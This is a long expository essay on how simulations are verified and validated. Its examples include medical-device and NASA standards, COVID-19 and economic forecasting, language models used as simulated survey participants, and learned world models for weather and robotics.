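An example from medicine shows how useful a measured error can be. The tibial tray, the metal plate in an artificial knee that sits on top of the shin bone, comes in several sizes. Manufacturers use a simulation to find the weakest size, which they then test for fatigue. ASME (2026) has published a full V&V 40 assessment of a model for this purpose. ASTM (2019), a standard for such simulations, reports a comparison with strain gauges at two places on a tray. The simulated stress was 6.8 per cent too low at one and 3.1 per cent too high at the other. If a simulation puts the stress in one size only 3 per cent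 above that in another, errors this large could reverse the order unless they are similar in both sizes. The manufacturer should then test both, which it could not have worked out from a validation score of 3.

Error figures are hardest to obtain where decision makers need them most. In another of Szabó's examples, a commander must decide whether to destroy a damaged military helicopter or have it flown 250 miles for repair. Nobody has tested a helicopter with exactly that damage, and Szabó accepts that predictions are reliable only within the range for which engineers have calibrated the model. Outside that range, nobody can measure the error in advance. The commander must then rely heavily on the quality of the evidence, and a score is a reasonable way to summarise it.

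A second objection is that the standards leave the thresholds to judgement. A team under pressure could set them low enough to pass, or lower them after seeing the scores. A universal threshold would be no better, because the acceptable error depends on the use. The best protection is to fix the thresholds before the results are known and have outsiders review them, which is why the FDA encourages companies to discuss their plans early.

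A related weakness, according to Barbedienne and colleagues, is that the frameworks rely largely on what modellers report about themselves, and a manufacturer that buys a model from a supplier has few ways to check it. Independent reviewers would help, and NASA gives its top score for technical review only if they reproduce the findings. But NASA doesn't require projects to hold technical reviews.

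Barbedienne and colleagues' main objection concerns simulations assembled from several models. Suppose ten models form a chain, each passing its result to the next, and each makes the result 3 per cent too large. Each would meet a tolerance of 5 per cent, but the final result is about 34 per cent too large, because 1.03¹⁰ is about 1.34. If the errors are random and independent, each with a standard deviation of 3 per cent, they partly cancel, but the final result's standard deviation is still about 9.5 per cent. Connecting the models can also produce behaviour that none of them shows alone.

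Simulated clinical trials have this structure. In *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues (2024) describe a trial of a device that slows the blood in a bulging brain artery so that the bulge closes. The trial combined models of the artery and the device, and counted a treatment as successful if the blood slowed by more than 35 per cent. If that rule were a poor predictor of which bulges close, the trial's result could be wrong even with a perfect flow calculation. Pathmanathan and colleagues propose a hierarchical assessment for such trials.

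Data on the complete system are often missing, especially early in a design, so Barbedienne and colleagues suggest first finding out how strongly each model affects the final result. Engineers can then concentrate on the models that matter most. This analysis shows where an error would affect the result most, provided that the simulation includes all the important connections between its parts, but it doesn't show that the simulation as a whole is accurate.

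## Can models of epidemics, economies and people be validated?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) write in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that "verification and validation of numerical models of natural systems is impossible". The standards in the previous section, by contrast, assume that engineers can validate a model if they collect enough evidence. The paper's main examples are models of groundwater and rock chemistry, which US agencies wanted to use to judge a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Oreskes and her coauthors add that the same problem affects many biological and economic models.

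### The case against validation

Oreskes and colleagues accept that someone can verify a piece of mathematics, because it is a closed system in which every symbol has a fixed meaning. A groundwater model is open because it depends on rock properties that geologists have sampled in only a few places, and on extra assumptions, such as that the minerals have reached chemical equilibrium with the water. If its prediction fails, the fault may lie in the main theory or in any of these assumptions. If the prediction succeeds, two errors may have cancelled, or a different model might have fitted the data equally well. Observations can therefore *confirm* a model to some degree, but they can't prove it.

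Engineers reply that validation never meant proof. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, quote the simulation specialist Sargent's definition, under which a model's output needs only "the accuracy required for the model's intended purpose". On this reading, part of the dispute is about words. Estimating a model's error, with an interval around the estimate, is one way to confirm the model by degree, and Oreskes and colleagues themselves want modellers to show how closely a model corresponds to the world and where it stops doing so. Rykiel (1996) found the same confusion in ecology, where some researchers called validation essential and others called it impossible.

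The reply leaves two difficulties. The first is that somebody has to decide what is adequate. Even if a model of a waste store is adequate for showing that the store complies with a regulation, the regulation itself may be inadequate.

The other, more serious difficulty is that a model can only be shown to be adequate where there are data, and a waste store has to work for thousands of years. If a model's growth rate for some quantity is wrong by 0.1 percentage points a year, the model is off by 2 per cent after 20 years, which measurements might not detect, and by a factor of 2.7 after 1,000 years. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater models that researchers had checked years later. None had predicted accurately, usually because the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen a change in it. Five models are too few to estimate a failure rate, but all of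 them had been used for the kind of prediction needed here.

The engineers' answer therefore works well for an artificial knee, which a manufacturer can test many times under conditions close to its use, but much less well for predicting a single future that differs from the past.

### What changes when people are part of the system

The procedure for extrapolation described earlier needs a reliable theory, such as conservation of energy, to connect a model's less reliable parts. Models of societies have some firm rules, such as that every payment one party makes is received by another, and that nobody can recover from a disease without catching it. But these rules are of very little help in predicting whether people will stay at home when a government asks them to.

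Experiments are also scarce. Economists can test a job-training programme on a few hundred randomly chosen people, but nobody can repeat the spring of 2020 without a lockdown. Modellers mostly rely on one historical record, and many different sets of model rules can fit it.

Suppose weekly infections go 100, 200, 400, 800, so each infected person infects two others on average. In one model, 1.2 of these infections happen at school and 0.8 elsewhere. In another, 0.4 happen at school and 1.6 elsewhere. Both match the data exactly. If the government closes the schools, the first model predicts 640 infections the following week and a shrinking epidemic, while the second predicts 1,280 and continued growth. A survey of where people caught the disease would help to choose between the models, but more data on total infections before the closure would not.

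Behaviour may also change. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised this as a general objection, now known as the *Lucas critique*, to using economic models to compare policies. The models of the time estimated relationships from past data, such as the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation was high, and assumed they would still hold under a new policy. But people act on their expectations. If a government deliberately keeps inflation high, workers and firms will come to expect it and adjust wages and prices, and the old relationship may disappear.

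A shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it normally sells 100 coats a week, and sold 150 in each of the few weeks when it held a surprise sale. A model that matches all these weeks predicts that if the shop holds a sale in the first week of every four, it will sell 450 coats over the four weeks. But customers soon learn the timetable and wait for the sale. The shop sells 190 coats in the sale week and 70 in each of the other three, a total of 400, which is the same as if it had held no sale, and nearly half of them go at a discount.

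Economists have responded by building models on people's preferences and on technology, which a new policy is less likely to change. Engineers similarly rely on the most dependable theory available, but theories of how people choose are much less dependable than the laws of motion. The critique matters less for a small tax change of a familiar kind, which is close to the existing data, than for an untried policy, which gives people a reason to behave in new ways.

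Forecasts can change behaviour too. If a forecast of 1,000 deaths frightens people into staying at home and 400 die, the forecast was wrong, but it may have been right about what would have happened if people had gone out as usual. Nobody can check that, because people stayed at home.

### CovidSim

CovidSim, a program from Imperial College London, simulates individual people who meet at home, school, university and work. The UK government relied on it in part when choosing its COVID-19 policy in March and April 2020. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (2021), Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues examined how uncertain the program's predictions were. They counted 940 input parameters, many of them unused for COVID-19. They explored 60 of these with advice from CovidSim's developers, then varied the 19 that mattered most, running the program about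 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

In both scenarios the government isolates cases, quarantines households, closes schools and universities, and imposes social distancing. The closures and distancing start when weekly admissions to intensive care rise above one threshold and stop when they fall below another.

| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People each case infects when nobody is immune | 2.4 | 2.6 |
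| Weekly admissions that start and stop the measures | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
| Average relative uncertainty of the inputs | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Average relative uncertainty of predicted deaths | 61% | 39% |
| Share of the variance due to three inputs alone | about 50% | about 67% |

The three inputs are the time between catching the disease and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before cases isolate. The last two describe how people and governments respond, where theory is weakest.

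The uncertainty of the predictions is two to three times that of the inputs. This isn't necessarily a fault in the program, since the product of 19 independent inputs would have a relative uncertainty more than four times that of each one. But it matters a great deal to a government that sees only one number. For the stricter scenario, Imperial's report of March 2020 gave 8,700 deaths. The average in Edeling and colleagues' runs was almost twice as high, and there was a small chance of five or six times as many. For the looser scenario, a single standard run reaches 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but with other plausible inputs the same program reaches that total in under 200.

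Even these wide ranges didn't capture the actual UK deaths well. The stricter scenario clearly predicted too few, and in both scenarios the epidemic grew too slowly at first, probably because it had really started earlier than the modellers assumed. Varying the parameters can't correct a wrong starting date or a missing process. The two scenarios also didn't exactly match what the government did, so the model's equations can't be responsible for the whole mismatch. Similarly, a climate model with sound physics can give a wrong projection if the assumed emissions are wrong. Edeling and colleagues point out that Imperial's team had not claimed to predict the death count. Its main message was that the country would need several measures at once, and a model can support that conclusion with much less accuracy than it would take to forecast deaths.

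### Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

Short-term forecasts are easier to score. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected predictions from many teams before the outcomes were known. By May 2022 it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on their forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. One of these was a baseline that predicted the same number of deaths as in the latest week, with a range based on past changes. The score penalises ranges that are too wide and ranges that miss the outcome, so lower is better.

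| Forecast horizon | Baseline's average score | Best model's average score | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 35.8 | 24.9 | 11 |
| 4 weeks | 70.1 | 39.9 | 19 |

The error grows quickly with the horizon, but the advantage over the baseline grows too, from about 30 to 43 per cent for the best model. Last week's figure is already a decent forecast for one week ahead. Only a few teams regularly forecast further ahead. The two that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state had errors 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, mainly because they underestimated how far deaths could rise.

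The most reliable forecast was an ensemble that combined all the eligible models. Its error was 39 per cent lower than the baseline's, and its 95 per cent ranges contained the true value 90 per cent of the time, compared with only 31 per cent for one model. As with the averages of engineering models discussed earlier, combining forecasts removed only the errors that the models didn't share. Most models predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, so the ensemble did as well. In some of the fastest waves, when hospitals most needed a good forecast, its 95 per cent ranges contained the true value less than 80 per cent of the time.

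This record is real validation, because the forecasts were compared with a baseline and could not be adjusted afterwards. But it covers only forecasts of what would happen, while a government deciding whether to close schools needs to know what effect closing them would have. The best performers included models that represented how the disease spreads and models that mostly extended trends. A model that mostly extends trends can score well without including anything about schools.

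### Forecasts of economic programmes

Randomised trials measure the effect of an intervention, so economists can score predictions of those effects. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reports two sets of prediction errors, in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome. The older set comes from 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, such as cash transfers. Vivalt left out one study at a time and predicted its result from the other studies of the same programme and outcome. The median error was 0.093 SD, but some very large misses pulled the average up to 0.170 SD.

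More recently, Vivalt asked language models to predict the effects measured in trials from the trials' published plans. The results had not appeared when the models' training data ended. The latest model tested, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 results from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations (SD) and an average error of 0.098 SD. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of results contained between 75 and 83 per cent.

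This is good evidence that a model can predict responses to interventions it hasn't seen, at least on average. But the sample favours well-described studies, because only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions that Vivalt's procedure generated from the plans could be matched closely enough to a published result and passed the other checks. Nearly all the studies were trials, which treat a limited number of people while the rest of the economy carries on as before. A course that teaches 500 people to weld may raise their wages, but teaching five million may create so many welders that wages fall, and then the trial's result won't apply, however well the model predicted it.

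### Language models as simulated people

Vivalt asked for the size of an effect directly. Other researchers have language models play the individual participants, then add up their answers. Early results were encouraging. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments. Across 476 effects, the correlation between the simulated and actual values was 0.85, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. However, correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it would be a perfect 1 even if every simulated effect were twice the real one.

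*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes another early study, which tried to imitate particular people. Researchers interviewed over 1,000 people for two hours each and built a "digital twin" of each from the transcript. The twins matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own earlier answers. For example, if people repeat their answers 80 per cent of the time, a twin with this score matches them 68 per cent of the time.

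That result doesn't show how much the interview contributed, because the researchers may have asked questions that most people answer alike. Peng and colleagues therefore added baselines in 19 new studies with 1,784 people who had already answered over 500 questions. They compared each person's new answers with those of a twin built from the earlier ones. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, where the error is a fraction of the answer scale.

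| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75 per cent is only two percentage points better than that of a model given no information about the person, and random answers reach 63 per cent. The 500 answers helped to rank people, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between them.

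The twins did not predict averages much better. On a typical question, their average answer was 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, an error Peng and colleagues compare with that of surveying about ten people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

One of the studies suggests that earlier tests were too easy. People tend to stick with the preselected option. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous version of the experiment, but not in a new one. They had probably learned the famous result from their training data. If so, reproducing it is no more evidence of predictive ability than a tuned model's fit to its tuning data. Most of these results are for GPT-4.1, which is now old. Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but never got a correlation above 0.232. Newer models may do better, but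 they need testing on new questions against the same baselines.

### Predicting the response to a new policy

Policymakers usually care more about how a policy would change people's behavior than about what people are like. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and four smaller open models to simulate the participants in two field trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination in Sweden and rural Ghana. They tested the simulated averages, individuals and responses to the encouragement separately.

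When the models had no data from the trial itself, the vaccination rates they predicted were wrong by up to 75 percentage points. In the Swedish data kept for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points. Four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

Batistoni and colleagues then trained the open models on a pilot sample, a fifth of each trial. Most simulated vaccination rates then matched the real ones to within sampling error. In Sweden, where participants had answered questions about their attitudes to vaccines, the models also predicted individuals somewhat better, cutting the squared error by 15 to 17 per cent compared with assuming everyone had the average chance of being vaccinated. A simple regression on four of those attitude questions did just as well.

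The models still did not capture how people respond to the payment, although the simulation would have looked excellent to someone who checked only the vaccination rates. By chance, the payment's effect in the pilot was only 1.6 points, and the models trained on the pilot alone predicted 1.6 to 2.8. They reproduced the pilot's result, including its sampling error.

The trial was a weak test of the improved models. Their typical error across the five Swedish treatments was 2.3 to 3.0 points, and they passed because sampling noise in the real data could produce an error of up to 3.5. A forecast that no treatment would have any effect also passed, with an error of 2.3. As with the engineering models earlier, imprecise data made the test easier to pass. Halving the noise would take about four times as many participants, or roughly 20,000 people in the Swedish test sample.

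These results are compatible with Vivalt's. If 75 per cent of people get vaccinated, the standard deviation is 43 percentage points, so GPT-6 Astra's average error of 0.098 SD would be about 4 points, nearly as large as the effect of the Swedish payment. Forecasts with errors of that size can help someone choose which of fifty programmes to try first, but they are a poor substitute for a trial of the one payment a government is about to introduce. Astra is much more capable than the models Batistoni and colleagues used, and nobody has yet scored it on the harder task of simulating participants one by one.

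### From simulated people to simulated societies

The tests so far concern people who answer separately. In a simulated society the agents also influence one another, so errors can grow. Most studies that have measured variety find less of it among simulated people than among real ones, according to a review cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). A well-known example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows why this matters. A hundred people are in a square, and each will join a riot once enough others have joined. If the numbers they require are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person starts, the second follows, and eventually everyone joins. If everyone instead requires 50 others, which is almost the same average, nobody joins. A simulation that represents the average person correctly could therefore still be completely wrong about what the crowd does.

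Few modellers have tested for such errors. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations in which language-model agents interact. As a main test, fourteen checked for a loose resemblance to known social patterns, twelve asked people or other language models whether the behaviour was believable, and twelve compared the results with human data (some used more than one test). Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make the old problems of social simulation worse. The agents seem more lifelike than ones that follow simple rules, but researchers can't inspect the reasons for their behaviour and so have more trouble finding out which mechanism produced a result.

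An easier check is to change something that shouldn't affect the result. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play a ten-round game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. They described the same player in prose, in a bulleted list or in a table, without changing the meaning. The format alone changed GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by 1 point. Someone who had used only one format with GPT-5.2 could have published an effect of formatting as a finding about human cooperation.

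Ye and colleagues want the strictest checks of this kind for simulations that evaluate policies. The checks serve roughly the same purpose as a grid study for a flow program. If the result stays the same across formats, it probably doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice, but the results from every format may still rest on the same mistaken idea of how people behave, which only data on real people's responses can expose.

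## Can simulators learned from data be held to the same tests?

The language models in the previous section are one kind of simulator that developers train on data instead of building from equations. Others forecast the weather, imitate slow physics programs, or generate video of what a robot's camera will see if the robot moves its arm. In AI research, a *world model* is a model that predicts how an environment will change in response to actions.

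The equations for a thrown ball still apply at 80 metres per second even if nobody has thrown one faster than 20, although they may leave something out. A neural network trained on the slower throws contains only *weights*, numbers adjusted during training so that the network reproduces those throws. Many sets of weights fit these throws about equally well but predict different results at 80 metres per second, and the data give no basis for choosing among them.

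*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, by John Jakeman, Lorena Barba and two coauthors, makes 16 recommendations for trained models of physical systems. Its running example is a glacier in Greenland. Engineers run a conventional ice-flow program many times and train a network to imitate it. The network calculates the speed of the ice for any thickness and friction in much less time than the program takes. The engineers then adjust the friction until the calculated speeds match those measured on the glacier, and run the network under future conditions.

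Training is a form of calibration, with the weights as the parameters, but Jakeman and colleagues use "calibration" only for the second step, when engineers keep the weights fixed and adjust a physical input. The glacier network has been fitted twice, and the data used in either fit cannot also validate it. A fairer test would be to predict how quickly the line where the ice begins to float has moved over the past decade.

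The network also inherits the faults of the program it imitates. The ice-flow program in the example uses simplified equations to save computing time, so even a perfect imitation would contain the error from that simplification.

### Verification without a known rate

The strictest test of a conventional program is whether its error shrinks at the rate theory predicts. Mathematicians have worked out a rate for some learned models, such as Gaussian processes, but not for most neural networks. There is also no standard way to enlarge a network as the data increase, and training often gets stuck at a mediocre solution.

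Suppose a network's error is 8 per cent with 1,000 training examples, 4 per cent with 4,000 and 2 per cent with 16,000. The error halves each time the data quadruple, as it often does with random sampling. With 64,000 examples the error would be 1 per cent if this pattern continued, but it is 1.9 per cent. The program may have a bug, but the data could also be noisy, the network too small or the training stuck. When the earlier rod program failed to reach second order, a bug was the obvious explanation because the theory left few others.

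Jakeman and colleagues suggest some substitutes. Developers can train the network several times, with different data samples and random starting weights, and report how much the error varies. If five runs give errors of 2, 2, 3, 2 and 11 per cent, publishing only the best run would hide a serious weakness. Developers can also generate artificial data from a network with random weights and check whether the training program can recover that network's predictions. This is the nearest equivalent of a manufactured solution, since the right answer is known exactly.

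When a network imitates a conventional program, engineers can at least compare the two on new inputs. A network trained directly on observations, such as a video model, has no stated equations to solve, so verification covers only the software, and nearly all the evidence has to come from validation.

### Where does the domain of validation end?

Machine-learning developers use "validation" for a different check: they set aside part of their data and test the model on it. This estimates accuracy on cases similar to the training data, and the estimate can be too high. If a developer splits hourly weather records at random, a test record from 3 p.m. often falls between training records from 2 and 4 p.m., so a model can score well by interpolating. Validation in the engineer's sense needs data from the conditions in which people will use the model.

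Those conditions are hard to delimit when a model has many inputs. An engineer could define the domain of validation as the middle 95 per cent of the training values for each input. If the inputs are independent, about 90 per cent of ordinary new cases fall inside this domain when there are two inputs, but only 0.6 per cent (0.95¹⁰⁰) do when there are 100, so almost every case counts as extrapolation. If the ranges are widened to include all the training values, most of the domain contains no training data. Dividing each of 100 ranges into a high half and a low half gives about 10³⁰ combinations, and a million training examples can cover at most a million of them. Real inputs are rarely independent, which makes the network's task easier but also gives the region containing the data an irregular shape that nobody can write down as a list of limits.

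NASA's 2026 handbook therefore puts much of the burden on the training data. It recommends that engineers explain where the data came from and test the network on independent data. It also lists evidence they may need to present:

- There are enough data to fit every parameter of the network with the necessary confidence.
- The data include *off-nominal* cases, meaning faults and unusual conditions as well as normal operation.
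- Engineers have looked for coincidental patterns.
- The data aren't so clean that the network will fail on noisy real measurements.

The first item is hard to satisfy literally. Many combinations of weights give nearly the same predictions, so the data can't determine the value of each weight, just as they couldn't determine the parameter of the simple machine. Testing the predictions is more realistic.

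The check for coincidences matters because ordinary test data may contain the same coincidences as the training data. If every recorded failure of a valve happened on one test stand, whose thermometer reads two degrees too high, a network could learn to predict failure from the thermometer reading. It would pass a test on more data from that stand but make wrong predictions in flight. NASA also warns that an overly complex network is more likely to pick up such patterns, while one that is too simple can't reproduce the system's behaviour.

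Often only the developer can make these checks. According to the handbook, even "open" AI models usually come with public weights but not public training data, which may make evaluation difficult or impossible. Without the training data, an engineer can't be sure that a test is independent. The same problem arose when a famous experiment was used to test the simulated survey participants in the previous section.

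### What the standards cover so far

According to NASA, the existing process should work in most cases where an AI model predicts how a real system will respond, or contributes heavily to that prediction. It fits less well when AI only supports the work around a simulation. NASA's examples are chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and tools that transcribe speech or take notes, unless the accuracy of the notes is critical. NASA wants engineers to judge those tools by criteria from the AI field.

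ASME's *In-Person Committee Meeting Schedule* lists a May 2026 meeting of VVUQ 70, its subcommittee on machine learning, but ASME has not yet published a standard on the subject. The subcommittee's chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a proposed framework in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, which covers only models that predict physical values. Kaizer starts from a set of axioms that must hold for any credible model, then asks whether each can reasonably be shown to be true. He aims to catch errors that no expert has met before, which a checklist based on experience could miss.

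Kaizer treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven ones, in which engineers have knowledge beyond the current data. The idea is attractive because it would let a decision maker compare both kinds on one scale. The framework still needs expert judgement, though at a different point, because someone has to decide what counts as reasonably shown.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It doesn't cover drug discovery or office work. Its seven steps run from defining the question to deciding whether the model is adequate. They closely resemble the FDA's procedure for medical devices, and the first three draw on V&V 40. The FDA also wants training data to be relevant and reliable, and advises on keeping a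 model credible after it enters use.

The FDA's drug centre had already handled over 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In January 2026 the FDA and its European counterpart released ten guiding principles for AI in drug development, but in July the credibility guidance was still not final, according to Drug Discovery News. That month Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left. The acting commissioner said AI was still a top priority.

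### Storms stronger than any in the training data

To test how an AI weather model might handle a storm stronger than any on record, researchers can remove the strongest recorded storms from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained several versions of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on records from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data, and another used data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. For two more, they removed such storms from only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. The researchers then tested the versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

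Category 3 begins at winds of 178 kilometres per hour and Category 5 at 252, so the test storms were at least 40 per cent stronger than any in the second version's training data. That version could not forecast them accurately. But all the versions were about equally accurate for the world's weather as a whole, so the usual test score would not have revealed this failure. The score is an average over the whole map, and strong cyclones cover very little of it. If a model's error were ten times larger over one thousandth of the area, its average error would rise by less than 1 per cent.

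The versions trained without strong storms from just one ocean did better, showing some skill there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. The network could therefore extrapolate to a new place but not to a new intensity, which nobody could have established by inspecting its weights. FourCastNet is several years old, and newer models may behave differently. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to models trained in similar ways, and developers can check by repeating the experiment. Passing would show only that a model can extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5. Forecasting a storm stronger than any on record would require further extrapolation.

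### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also fail when the inputs are familiar but the task is new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it became good at predicting where a planet would go next. They then trained it a little further on a related task, calculating the force on a planet. This should have been easy if the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, which gives the force directly. But the forces it produced implied a formula that did not resemble Newton's and that changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaved as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

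The test is indirect, because the network might contain something like the law without using it after the additional training. Researchers also dispute whether networks represent such models internally at all, as Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues note in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026). Either way, an engineer could not take the accurate positions as evidence of accurate forces. Similarly, in the earlier furnace wall example, a correct surface temperature could go with a heat loss that was wrong by a fifth.

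Engineers need reliable theory to extrapolate, and a network trained only on data doesn't supply it. Jakeman and colleagues report progress for hybrid models, which keep trusted equations and use a network only for a less reliable part. They say that purely learned models still need much more research.

A hybrid also makes it easier to define the domain of validation. If a network predicts only how well insulation conducts heat at a given temperature, it has one input, and an engineer can check whether temperatures in the new furnace stay within the tested range. The hybrid also conserves energy however inaccurate the network is. A network that predicts the behavior of the whole furnace from its drawings has thousands of inputs, and its predictions are not guaranteed to conserve energy.

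### Ranking robots in a simulated video

Robot developers want to compare many versions of a *policy*, the program that chooses a robot's movements, but real trials are slow and can break things. The Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google's video generator Veo to show what a two-armed robot's cameras would see as the robot moved. They compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks. The simulator predicted which versions would do better, in ordinary scenes and in scenes with unfamiliar objects or backgrounds.

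This is proper validation, since it compares the simulated results with physical trials. But there may be too few trials to confirm the ranking of versions with similar success rates. If the researchers had divided 1,600 trials evenly, each version would have had 200. With a success rate near 50 per cent, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points between two versions could then easily be due to chance.

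A good ranking doesn't require accurate values, and neither does a high correlation in the simulated surveys. A simulator that halved every success rate would still put the policies in the right order. It would be good enough for choosing which policy to develop further, but not for deciding whether one is safe enough to work beside people. NASA's process should apply to both uses because the video here predicts how a real system will respond, even though video generators are on NASA's list of poor fits.

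Schwoebel and colleagues observe that a policy's score in a learned simulator includes the simulator's error. That error may not be independent of the policy's. If both networks learned from recordings with few dropped objects, the policy may grip an object too loosely while the simulator still shows it being held. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Safe World Models* that the value of such an evaluation depends on how independent the simulator is of the system it tests and whether it covers the conditions of use.

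### What predictive accuracy leaves out

Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that predictive accuracy alone cannot show that a world model is safe, because an error has to pass through several stages before it does harm. In their example, a robot's memory loses track of an obstacle that has gone out of view. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay in the controls leaves too little time to stop. Testing only the predictions would miss the delay, and could also miss the memory error if no obstacle went out of view in the test scenes.

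What a model may leave out depends partly on what its developers trained it to predict. The table condenses the survey's comparison.

| What the model predicts | What may go wrong |
|---|---|
| A compressed internal state | The compression may discard a hazard, and auditors can't easily see what is missing |
| Only rewards or values needed for a task | Facts that matter for safety but not for the task may be absent |
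| Images or video | A realistic picture may hide wrong physics or wrong causes |
| Objects and their positions | The model may miss rare or hidden objects |
| Future events together with the robot's own actions or scores | One shared error may affect both |

A delivery robot might use a model that predicts only how long a trip will take. If the robot passes a person and a cardboard box at the same speed, the model can predict trip times without distinguishing the person from the box. Even if its predictions were perfect, it would be a poor basis for deciding how close the robot may come to either.

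Planning makes the problem worse, because a planner picks the action with the best predicted outcome and so tends to pick one that the model overrates. Suppose it compares 100 plans that would really turn out equally well, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will be overrated by about 2.5 on average. Testing the model on randomly chosen plans would not reveal this, because its errors average zero across such plans.

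A learned simulator can also fit its data well without capturing causes. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes learning that poor visibility goes with collisions from knowing what will happen if visibility gets worse. For example, human drivers slow down in fog. If they slow down just enough to keep the accident rate constant, a model trained on their records will predict no extra accidents in fog. An automated car that kept its speed in fog because of this prediction would be in danger. Zou adds that the assumptions and operating limits on which a safety argument depends usually lie outside the world model, so engineers have to supply them separately.

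### World models written as programs

Some of these difficulties disappear if the world model is an ordinary program that people can read. Schwoebel and colleagues use a language model to write such a program from rules stated in plain language. Their software accepts the program only if it has the right form and runs without breaking conditions that must always hold, such as a queue never having a negative length. A second language model can also review the program for faults.

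The researchers tested this on three small worlds for which they had hand-written correct programs: a software team's backlog, a shared orchard and a hospital's triage queue. The accepted programs were exact in all 24 simulations of 20 steps. A language model that predicted each next state directly made mistakes in all 24, the first after 2.3 steps on average. A small network trained on 10,000 examples answered none of the questions about conditions far outside its training range, while the programs answered all of them.

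Small errors add up quickly in a simulation of many steps. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 20-step simulation is entirely correct 82 per cent of the time. If the chance is 10 per cent, it is entirely correct 12 per cent of the time. A program written with the correct rules doesn't accumulate these errors, however long it runs.

The comparison somewhat favors the programs. The researchers used small language models that run on home computers, and had them predict step by step as a stand-in for a world model trained for the job. More importantly, the rules of these worlds were completely known. Schwoebel and colleagues limit their claim to systems that someone can describe with named variables and explicit rules, and leave camera images and similar data to learned models.

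Even there, "verified" means less than it does for the solvers discussed earlier. When a weaker language model wrote the programs, the checks accepted every one, although none was exact in all its branches. The researchers knew the better programs were exact only because they had correct versions to compare them with, which a user who needs the program written wouldn't have.

Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that the checks also can't show that the stated rules are true. If patients get worse after four hours under the triage queue's rules, but after two in reality, the program will reproduce the mistake exactly at every step. A correct program is enough for a board game, because the rules are the whole system, but a hospital would still have to compare the program with its patients' records.

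## What do AI safety proposals ask of a simulator of an AI's plans?

The programs in the last example predicted what would happen in a small orchard or a triage queue. Some AI safety researchers want a simulator that predicts what would happen in the real world if an AI system carried out a plan, which is a much harder task.

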